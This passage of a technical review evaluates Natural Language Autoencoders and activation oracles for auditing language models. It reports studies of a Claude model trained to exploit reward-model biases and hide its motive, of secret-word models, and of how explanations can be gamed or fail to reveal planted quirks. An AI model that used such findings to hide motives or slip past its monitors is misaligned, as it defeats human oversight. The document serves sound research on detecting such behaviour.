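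One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what would have happened with a different prompt. Sood found evidence against this as a complete explanation in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*. In one experiment, Qwen answered survey questions after reading that most people had chosen a certain option. A simple classifier given the NLA explanations identified Qwen's answer almost perfectly, but its AUC for whether the majority's choice had changed that answer was only 0.577, about the same as the 0.579 from knowing the answer alone. A probe on the same activations reached 0.859, so the activations contained information about the majority's influence that the explanations left out. The probe's advantage was much smaller with a different kind of pressure, so this won't always be true.

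CHIVE is a limited test of what auditors do, because anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment directly, and most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that auditors often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour, but that such findings usually matter because of what they imply about behaviour. For example, learning that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if it would have stopped had it thought otherwise. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

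They also ran a text-only baseline for the NLA case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause and asked for five guesses. For the model that answered English prompts in foreign languages, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data in its first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10. In all four case studies, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right. Still, the results suggest that in these cases the NLA favoured one plausible idea over others, rather than supplying an idea nobody would have had.

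### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

If verbalizers use information that outsiders can't access, a model trained to explain itself should do better than a different model trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

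Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found the opposite when they trained models to describe what features and activations of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. For full activations, Llama 3.1 8B's own descriptions scored 49.7 out of 100, compared with 21.1 for Qwen3-8B's and at most 33.8 for those of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the older Llama 3 8B, a different model, scored 49.3, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from any special access a model has to itself. This is a good reason to build a verbalizer from a copy of its target, but the copy will also share the target's knowledge, which makes it harder to tell whose knowledge an answer reflects.

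### Which control removes which source

Each control changes one thing and leaves the verbalizer's other sources of information in place:

| Control | If the score stays as high, it may come from | What the control can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | The question and the verbalizer's own knowledge | Text inversion |
| Activations from another case | Stock answers, or guesses from the question | Text inversion |
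| A reader with the text but no activations | The text and general knowledge | Whether the verbalizer used the text in the same way |
| Same tokens after different earlier text | The tested tokens themselves | Recovery of the earlier text |
| Same text, target with different weights | The text or the verbalizer's own knowledge | Whether the finding affects behaviour |

An oracle that answers "the model is uncertain about its calculation" after a wrong multiplication is relying on the question if it gives the same answer with no activations. If it also gives that answer for a model working on a history essay, it is repeating a stock phrase. If it gives the answer only for arithmetic, a reader can probably do as well from the text alone.

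Changing the weights is the cleanest of these controls, but it suits learned secrets and habits, not a passing doubt about one sum. To test for doubt, a researcher could find two transcripts that start with different problems but then have the same wording up to the tested token, and use a probe to confirm that the activations differ. A text-only reader should attempt the same cases, since the different problems might be enough to tell the transcripts apart. If the oracle distinguishes them and the reader can't, the oracle got something from the activations that this reader couldn't get from the text.

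## Reconstruction scores and interventions as checks on explanations

Reconstruction scores and interventions don't rely on a grader, who might be too generous, to decide whether an explanation fits. An intervention changes an activation while the model is running, to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. A wrong explanation can still do well on either check.

### What a reconstruction score rewards

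A sentence can help rebuild an activation without being true of it. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which helps the reconstructor approximate the activation. The second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the apologetic words are enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second claim doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class lowers the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation.

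Šekrst and Geld conclude that an explanation can identify a state without correctly describing what it does. They compare the explanation to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find them but may be wrong about what the suspect did. The example is idealised, since changing a clause will usually shift the reconstruction a little. But the size of the shift depends on the wording, not on whether the clause is true.

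*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a more general result. Suppose someone swaps the words "confident" and "uncertain" in every explanation an NLA writes, and adds a step to the reconstructor that swaps them back. Writing $\pi$ for the swap, the new reconstructor computes

$$AR'(\pi(z)) = AR(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) = AR(z)$$

Every rebuilt activation and every reconstruction score stays the same. But a person reading the new explanations would think the model was confident whenever the old ones described it as uncertain. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out. The warm start makes such a complete swap unlikely in practice, because the verbalizer begins with ordinary English, but we still need other evidence that the words have kept their usual meanings.

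The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues point out that when the activation $H$ and the reconstructor's guess $u$ both have length one, the squared error is $2 - 2H \cdot u$. The best guess therefore points in the direction of $\mu$, the average of all the activations that the explanation could describe, and the smallest expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

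Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the smallest expected error is 2 with or without the explanation. Real activations are unlikely to be this symmetrical, so we can't infer from this example how much information NLAs lose in this way.

### Flipping one claim at a time

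Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction score depends on individual claims, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto measured the cosine similarity between each rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ and the real one, then adjusted it for the floor, the average similarity between mismatched pairs:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Mismatched pairs therefore score about 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The explanations scored 0.84. When the reconstructor received the input text instead of an explanation, it scored only 0.27, partly because it had learned to read explanations rather than ordinary text.

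A language model then changed one specific claim in an explanation at a time, leaving the rest unchanged. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than 0.05. Only 2.1% of 1,517 claims were grounded by this measure, compared with 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. An explanation could therefore name the wrong king or university and still score almost as high.

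The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, the reconstructor recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Claims in an explanation can also overlap. If four phrases suggest Korean history, changing one of them leaves three for the reconstructor to use. Specific claims could therefore matter a good deal together even if hardly any of them matters alone, which may be why swapping all the names, numbers and quotations at once hurt reconstruction so much in the July 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B.

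However, even a perfectly sensitive test might not find many more. Dingeto's probes recovered few specific facts from these activations, so the activations contained little that could support most of the names in an explanation.

The test also depends on careful editing. The first language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The reported figures come from another model's edits, 99% of which were valid.

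Dingeto also altered whole explanations to find out what the reconstructor was using:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of an explanation rather than its exact wording. The paraphrase results are good evidence that exact wording matters little. But masking the content words removes both the topic and the details, so that result doesn't show which of them the reconstructor needed.

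Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding a verbalizer for making grounded claims, using a measure of grounding for each clause. Scores on this measure improved, but a separate test of single claims showed no gain. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the measure counted.

### False claims that only one reconstructor can use

A reconstructor can also depend on a false claim because the claim is false in a predictable way. Dingeto found this by training small models on stories built from a fixed template. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation from a point before the activity, where the preceding text did not determine either of the last two facts.

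In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94, although only one of its five claims was true:

| Claim in the explanation | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
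| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied most on "paint", a false claim about something that hadn't happened yet. The word must have conveyed something else about the activation, through a convention that arose while the verbalizer and reconstructor were trained together. Dingeto calls such conventions private codes and found them in all five ordinary training runs. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded.

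These were tiny models with a few dozen possible words, so private codes may be much rarer in full-sized NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a code like "paint" could survive translation, since a French sentence about painting has the same false meaning.

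Replacing the reconstructor is therefore a better test than rewording the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* did this for two released NLAs, using the reconstructors to compare explanations with true and false accounts of a conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better when the accounts kept their original wording, which suggests that the two share some private code. Neither NLA's explanations helped much in rejecting nearly true accounts, so private codes can't be the main reason for that failure.

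A dishonest editor could also exploit the score. Dingeto took explanations of activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and replaced true words with words that weren't in the source text. A random false word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173 on average. When Dingeto chose the false word that kept the score highest, it fell by only 0.022, and anyone using the score to detect lies would miss most of these substitutions.

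A probe can do better, because editing the explanation doesn't change the activation. But on an ordinary copy of Pythia, the probe did no better than chance against the best-chosen lies (AUC 0.51). Its AUC reached 0.95 on a copy that Dingeto had trained to keep 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. This training didn't help with other words, so it would help an auditor only with facts the developers had thought to include.

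### NLAs that start from false descriptions

Another way to test the reconstruction score is to give an NLA a bad start and see whether training corrects it. In 2026, researchers did this with Qwen2.5-7B by changing the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start. The ordinary NLA they trained for comparison explained 70% of the variance in the activations.

In one experiment, they ended every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated this sentence, but it disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations within 100 rounds and 0.6% within 200. By the end, only 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage,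 one of them in reference to Carthage College, and neither praised it.

These results support the method. Explanations have limited length, so a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. Training can therefore remove at least some of the habits that a verbalizer picks up from Claude, including stock phrases that fit any case. A habit that varies with the input would be harder to remove. If Claude tended to attribute suspicion to models whenever a prompt looked artificial, the word "suspicious" would give the reconstructor information about the prompt, and training might keep it.

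In the most worrying experiment, Claude was told to write false statements related to each text. After the warm start, this NLA explained only 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for the ordinary one. By the end of training it had nearly caught up, with 68% against 70%. But the lenient Claude judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as accurate, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA, which had scored 21% before reinforcement learning. The two had almost the same reconstruction score, although the ordinary NLA made about ten times as many accurate claims.

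The false descriptions contained some useful information. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude's description traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages and invented a remark about Japanese pottery, but it correctly quoted "wheat" as the last word. The end of the text seems to matter most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the last token, explained 67% of the variance.

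The false claims may also have helped the reconstructor. If Claude often makes up fishing villages when it explains texts about crafts, a reconstructor can learn that a mention of a fishing village indicates a text about crafts. A person reading the same explanation would be misled.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. NLAs for larger models make more accurate claims. The source text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes and about a quarter of its more specific claims. That NLA explained only about 61% of the variance, less than either of the two Qwen NLAs. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed, but it is another reason not to use reconstruction scores to rank NLAs by accuracy.

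### Whether better reconstruction brings more truth

Within a single training run, explanations may still become more accurate as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some reason to expect this when they deleted individual claims from explanations. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

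Šekrst and Geld instead think that a claim helps reconstruction by being close to the right subject, and that true claims are usually the closest. This explains why deleting a false but related claim can make reconstruction worse. If an explanation of a passage about Korean history names a king the passage doesn't mention, the name is wrong but still provides a clue to the subject. The test also covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is planning to deceive".

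If the reward favoured truth strongly enough, false claims should become rarer with training. In the Claude NLAs their rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that things got worse in the three open models they studied. They combined the share $R$ of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number $D$ of writing defects per explanation, both relative to the end of the warm start:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

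This confabulation index rose with the fraction of variance explained. The correlation between them was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, another open model.

These correlations are less alarming than they sound, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Most of the rise in the index also seems to come from bad writing. Writing defects rose from fewer than one per explanation to about one and a half, while the share of unsupported claims, which was already high, rose by at most 11 percentage points. Still, the explanations clearly didn't become more truthful as reconstruction improved. The same NLAs did get better at distinguishing closely related texts, so their explanations became more informative.

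The increase in false claims may be avoidable. Lek and colleagues tried a different reward, which they call Flow-NLA. They add noise to the activation and reward explanations that help a model remove the noise. In the example with four directions, knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because the noisy activation may already suggest that left is unlikely. For Gemma, 61% of claims were unsupported with this reward, compared with 78% with the usual one, and the explanations were about equally useful for answering questions. The share also fell for Qwen and Apertus, but only to 72% and 73%, so a reader would still have to distrust most claims.

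More training can also make an NLA less useful to an auditor. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for identifying when a book was written and less likely to mention a suitable technique for a maths problem. The verbalizer may drop information that helps an auditor to make room for information that helps the reconstructor more. One weakness of the maths test is that the judge accepts any plausible technique, whether or not the model used it.

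### Changing the activation

Interventions can test whether a state does what an explanation claims, which a reconstruction score can't. Šekrst and Geld's template for this is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then arrived at Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should have made no difference.

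Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to run a similar test on the couplet about the carrot. They took the explanation from the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers used the difference to steer Opus 4.6:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

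Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The steering changed the activation at only one token, the line break. When it was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, which is a stricter test because nothing of the original activation remains. The replacement didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The choice of layer may therefore have caused the failure in Opus, though the explanation could also have left out something the model needed.

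### Whether the edit carries its own content

The steering vector for the couplet was made from text about a mouse, so it may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". It would have that effect whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a second experiment that avoids it.

In this experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward, but always gave an odd one without the formula. The researchers edited explanations from the end of the formula so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered with the average difference from five explanations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random steering vector.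 All its answers were still numbers.

The edit changed "reward" to "penalty" and didn't add the word "odd", so the steering can't have worked just by promoting a word from the edited text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. But the result is fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

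Šekrst and Geld object that the steering vector may carry the content of the edit, so the model responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment links an internal state to the choice of number, but that state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, since steering would have the same effect in each case.

The objection applies to more than the word "belief". The calculation subtracts one rebuilt activation from another, so most of what the two explanations share cancels out, leaving roughly the difference between "penalty" and "reward" as the reconstructor represents them. The researchers scale this difference to a chosen strength, so even an edit that barely changed the reconstruction can produce strong steering. Someone who had never seen the NLA's explanation could write two sentences about rewards and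 penalties, run them through the reconstructor, and might get a vector that works just as well. If so, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can translate words into effective changes to the model, but it would provide little evidence about whether the verbalizer had described the original activation correctly.

A random vector is too weak a comparison to settle this. Most random directions mean nothing to the model, so almost any meaningful edit should have more effect on its answers. It would be more informative to compare the edit with:

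- a vector made from sentences that someone wrote without seeing the explanation;
- an edit of the same kind about something irrelevant, such as a reward for long answers;
- the same vector in a case where the explanation doesn't mention a reward.

Deleting a claim is a cleaner test than replacing it. If researchers removed the rabbit from the explanation without adding a mouse, any new rhyme would have to come from the model. As a comparison, they could delete the irrelevant white jacket instead. The claimed plan would be more credible if the ending changed only when they deleted the rabbit. A vector that subtracts "rabbit" could still suppress the word directly, so the researchers should also apply it to a poem that ends in "rabbit" but whose explanation mentions no such plan.

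Suppose an NLA explanation describes the model as uncertain about its calculation. A researcher could change "uncertain" to "confident", steer the model with the resulting difference vector, and count how often it rechecks its work. Fewer checks would suggest that the vector affects checking, but it might have the same effect when the model has no doubts. The researcher would also need to steer the model in matched transcripts with no sign of doubt, ideally ones in which it checks its work out of habit. If the vector reduces checking equally in both cases, the experiment does not support the explanation of this particular activation.

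Steering can also fail when an explanation is right. In Dingeto's experiments, changing information that a probe could read reliably from the activation had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. The model may not use that information at that point, or may also store it elsewhere. A failed intervention is therefore better evidence against a claim about why the model did something than against a claim about what it has represented.

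Šekrst and Geld suggest using edited explanations to test claims about what a state does. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, they would mark the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they would steer with the difference and credit the claim according to how many of its predictions about the model's behaviour come true. "Unverified" is the right label because Dingeto's test often misses information that is present. The predictions would need to be specific enough to fail, and someone should write them down before the steering begins. Otherwise, a grader could find a way to fit whatever the model did next to the claim.

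## Putting the controls together in one audit

A researcher who wants to know how far to trust a verbalizer needs to run several controls on the same cases. The procedure proposed here takes its parts from existing methods, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. Write down the question, the layer and token positions to read, and the scoring rule before generating any explanations that count.
2. Choose cases in which the researcher has planted the truth.
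3. Generate one explanation per case and keep it, however odd it is.
4. Split each explanation into separate claims.
5. Have graders who don't know the answers match explanations to cases, with decoys at several distances.
6. Repeat the grading with swapped cases, with a verbalizer that gets no activations, and with a reader that gets only the text.
7. Calculate the role of luck from the number of cases, not the number of claims or tokens.
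8. Report every result, including the failures.

The first step stops a researcher from trying many settings and reporting the best. The choice of settings can change the results a good deal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA for Qwen3-8B mentioned a model's secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. For six of the secret words, it also did better with activations from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. A researcher can look for good settings on practice cases, as long as those cases don't count towards the result.

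The question put to an oracle also needs fixed wording, because a questioner who knows the answer can give it away. Šekrst and Geld recall Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to solve sums by tapping a hoof. Hans satisfied a commission of experts, but Oskar Pfungst showed that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reacting to the questioner's posture. An auditor who suspects deception and asks an oracle "What is the model hiding?" gives it a similar cue. Asking the same neutral question in every case prevents this.

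Planted cases give the researcher a record of the truth that doesn't depend on the explanation. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers could tell that these reasons were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

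For a language model, the planted truth can be a secret word, a concept that researchers add to the activations, or a habit taught through extra training. In some tests, it is less clear whether the relevant truth was planted. In one test from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B had to look up records with a broken tool and sometimes invented records. A judge then checked whether the explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The researchers knew the records were false, but not whether the model had represented them as false, which the explanations were supposed to reveal.

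### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an activation oracle can detect a subject that a model represents but doesn't mention. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher picks 60 everyday questions, such as how to spend a free afternoon, and has the model answer each one four times. Each time, the researcher adds a different concept to the model's activations, weakly enough that the reply seldom mentions it. For 30 of the questions, the four concepts are unrelated, such as the sea, a courtroom, bread and chess. For the other 30, they are closely related, such as the sea, a lake, a river and rain. The researcher then gives the oracle activations from each reply, always asks it "What is the model thinking about besides the user's request?", and keeps its first answer for each reply.

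For each of the 60 questions, a random draw selects one of the four concepts. A grader sees the name of that concept and the oracle's four answers in random order, and has to pick the answer that goes with the concept. All four options come from the same oracle, so the grader can't spot the right one by its style. No answer appears in more than one set of options, so the 60 choices are independent and the binomial formula applies. The probability of guessing at least $k$ correctly is

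$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{60}\binom{60}{j}(0.25)^j(0.75)^{60-j}$$

A grader who guesses on all 60 cases will get 15 right on average. The probability of guessing 21 or more correctly is 0.054 and of guessing 22 or more is 0.030, so the researcher sets the pass mark at 22. Graders whose true rate of correct matches is 45% have a 92% chance of passing. At 40%, the chance is only 74%, so 60 cases are enough to detect a fairly good oracle but could easily miss a weak one.

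The graders repeat the task with answers from three other sources:

| Source of the answers | Correct out of 60 | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle with activations | 31 | 0.00001 |
| Oracle without activations | 13 | 0.77 |
| Model that reads the reply but gets no activations | 24 | 0.007 |
| Person who knows the concept | 57 | Practically zero |

The person's descriptions show that graders can do the task when given good ones. The score of 13 suggests that nothing in the order or layout of the options gave the answer away. The oracle passes easily, but the model that read only the replies does too, so the added concepts must have left some trace in the text.

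The researcher compares the oracle with the text-only model on the questions where only one of them led to a correct match. Of these 21 questions, the oracle led to the correct match on 14 and the text-only model on 7. If neither source were better, the oracle would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The audit therefore hasn't shown that the oracle is better than a careful reading of the replies. If the oracle's advantage is really this large, the researcher would need about 160 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

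The result also depends on the decoys. Graders correctly matched 22 of the oracle's 30 answers when the decoys were unrelated concepts, but only 9 when they were closely related. Random guessing would get at least 9 right with probability 0.33. Graders can use the oracle's answers to tell the sea from a courtroom, but there is no good evidence that they can use them to tell it from a lake.

For the claim-by-claim test, the researcher splits the 60 answers that belonged to the selected concepts into 180 claims. Other graders see one claim and one concept at a time and judge whether the claim fits the concept, without knowing which pairs are genuine.

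| Kind of claim | Number | Accepted for its own concept | Accepted for another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as "something in nature" | 120 | 50% | 40% |
| Specific, such as "waves on a beach" | 60 | 35% | 10% |

The general claims look better than the specific ones when graders judge each claim only against its own concept. The swapped control shows that most of the general claims' credit comes from being easy to accept. By contrast, graders accept a specific claim three and a half times as often for its own concept as for another.

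The 180 claims aren't independent tests. If an answer mentions waves, a beach and salt water, the three claims will probably all be right or all be wrong. For each answer, the researcher should therefore subtract the share of claims accepted for another concept from the share accepted for the answer's own concept, then base the margin of error on the 60 differences.

Finally, the researcher publishes the 29 answers that graders failed to match. Suppose 11 are variations on "The model is thinking about how to help the user". An auditor who later gets that answer will know that this oracle tends to produce it when it has found nothing. Refusals and gibberish count as failures, because dropping them would raise the score.

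### Reading the pattern of results

The same matching score can mean different things depending on the other results:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Graders accept most claims, and accept them as often for other cases | The claims are too general to be informative |
| Matching succeeds with unrelated decoys but not with close ones | The explanations convey the topic and little else, as in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* |
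| Matching succeeds, but a text-only reader does as well | The verbalizer may be useful, but this test gives no reason to think it needed the activations |
| Matching succeeds even without activations | The question gives the answer away, the verbalizer already knows it, or the blinding has failed |
| Matching succeeds, but many individual claims are false | The explanations carry information, but readers shouldn't take the details literally |
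| Reconstruction is good, but changing specific claims hardly affects it | The score depends mostly on the gist, as Dingeto found for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Matching fails, but graders can match descriptions written by a person | The explanations lack usable information, or the researcher read the wrong layer or position |
| Graders can't match the person's descriptions either | The task is too hard or unclear, so the verbalizer's score is uninformative |
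| Matching succeeds and clearly beats the text-only reader | The verbalizer can report this kind of planted state from activations |

Even the last result applies only to the kind of state that the researcher planted. An oracle's ability to detect the sea doesn't establish that it is right when it outputs "the model is uncertain about its calculation". To test that output, the researcher would need cases in which uncertainty was planted or otherwise established.

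### Planted cases may be too easy

A planted state may also be easier to read than one that arises by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted oddities, such as a secret word or false beliefs about baking. They ran each model and its original version on ordinary web text, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations at the first five tokens. These averaged differences revealed the subject of the extra training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added the differences to the activations of a model trained on false baking facts, the model answered unrelated requests with text about cakes.

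An AI agent with access to this evidence was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Minder and colleagues suspect the models had overfitted to training data that was all about one thing. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although some models then learned the planted behaviour less well.

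Mixing in other data doesn't always make the planted behaviour harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared eight pairs of small models trained with and without unrelated data. Mixing made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two pairs and more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Their main experiment used 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted the quirks in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A language model that didn't know the quirk read the oracle's answers and guessed it, and a separate judge marked the guess. As a swapped control, they also had the judge mark guesses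 about models with the other quirks, to estimate how often it would give credit by mistake.

The investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained new models on text written by the quirky ones. The new models showed the quirk about as often as the originals, but the investigator identified it only 16.3% of the time. One possible reason is that the original training data had an unnatural style that left its own trace, while the new models learned from a model's ordinary replies, which lack that style. Accuracy fell further, to 10.8%, when the researchers worked the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted habit would arise.

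These models all had only about a billion weights, and the quirks were harmless, so the percentages won't carry over to an audit of a large model. But they show that a verbalizer's score on one set of planted cases can depend heavily on how the researcher planted them. In the worked example, the researcher planted all 60 concepts by the same method. A more careful researcher would also use secret words and trained habits, plant them in several ways, and report each score separately.

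### Oracles that miss what their own base model does

Most tests of activation oracles have another advantage over real audits. Researchers usually train the oracle on an ordinary model, then use it to read a copy that has learned a secret. An auditor of a production model may have no earlier version without the problem, particularly if the problem arose gradually. In that case, the auditor would have to train the oracle on the suspect model.

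In 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested this by training one oracle on a model that preferred Italian food and another on a model fixated on submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's quirk about as well as an oracle trained on an ordinary model did, but was consistently worse at detecting the quirk of the model it was trained on. This was true regardless of how the audited model had acquired the quirk.

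In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found the same with secret words in versions of Qwen3-8B. For models trained only to play the guessing game and give helpful hints, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the exact word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word, and only 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so they had picked it up from the activations but had learned not to report it. For models trained to refuse to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

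Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they describe as a speculative intuition. If a model always leans towards Italian food, that leaning is present in every activation the oracle is trained on, but the correct answers never mention it. The oracle therefore learns to ignore it, as it does anything else that all the activations share. The researchers tested the worst case, in which the quirk was fully present from the start of the oracle's training.

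These results call for changing the procedure when auditors will have to build a verbalizer from the suspect model. In that case, the researcher should build the test verbalizer from a model that already has the planted behaviour. Otherwise, a tool could score well in the audit even though it can't detect what it needs to find.

### The auditing game

An auditing game tests whether a tool helps someone reach the right conclusion about a model. It complements tests of individual claims, because a tool could make many accurate claims that no auditor can use, or could help an auditor even though many of its claims are false.

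Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The study listed 52 mistaken preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as liking recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

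Each agent could talk to the model and had some combination of an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search tool for the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented study. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Those without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

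The other conditions are just as informative:

- With all the training data available, NLAs raised the win rate further, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.
- With only the early training data, which contained the invented study, the search tool did well by itself and the NLA added nothing.
- NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mostly helped agents connect a habit to the motive behind it.

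In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations of the model's reply, and found one that called this an example of "known reward model biases". This is good evidence that an NLA can give an auditor a useful lead. It is also encouraging given the oracles' blind spots, because the researchers had built this NLA from the model with the hidden motive. But the evidence comes from only one model, and agents with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time when they had no training data.

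The choice of layer also helped. The researchers read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

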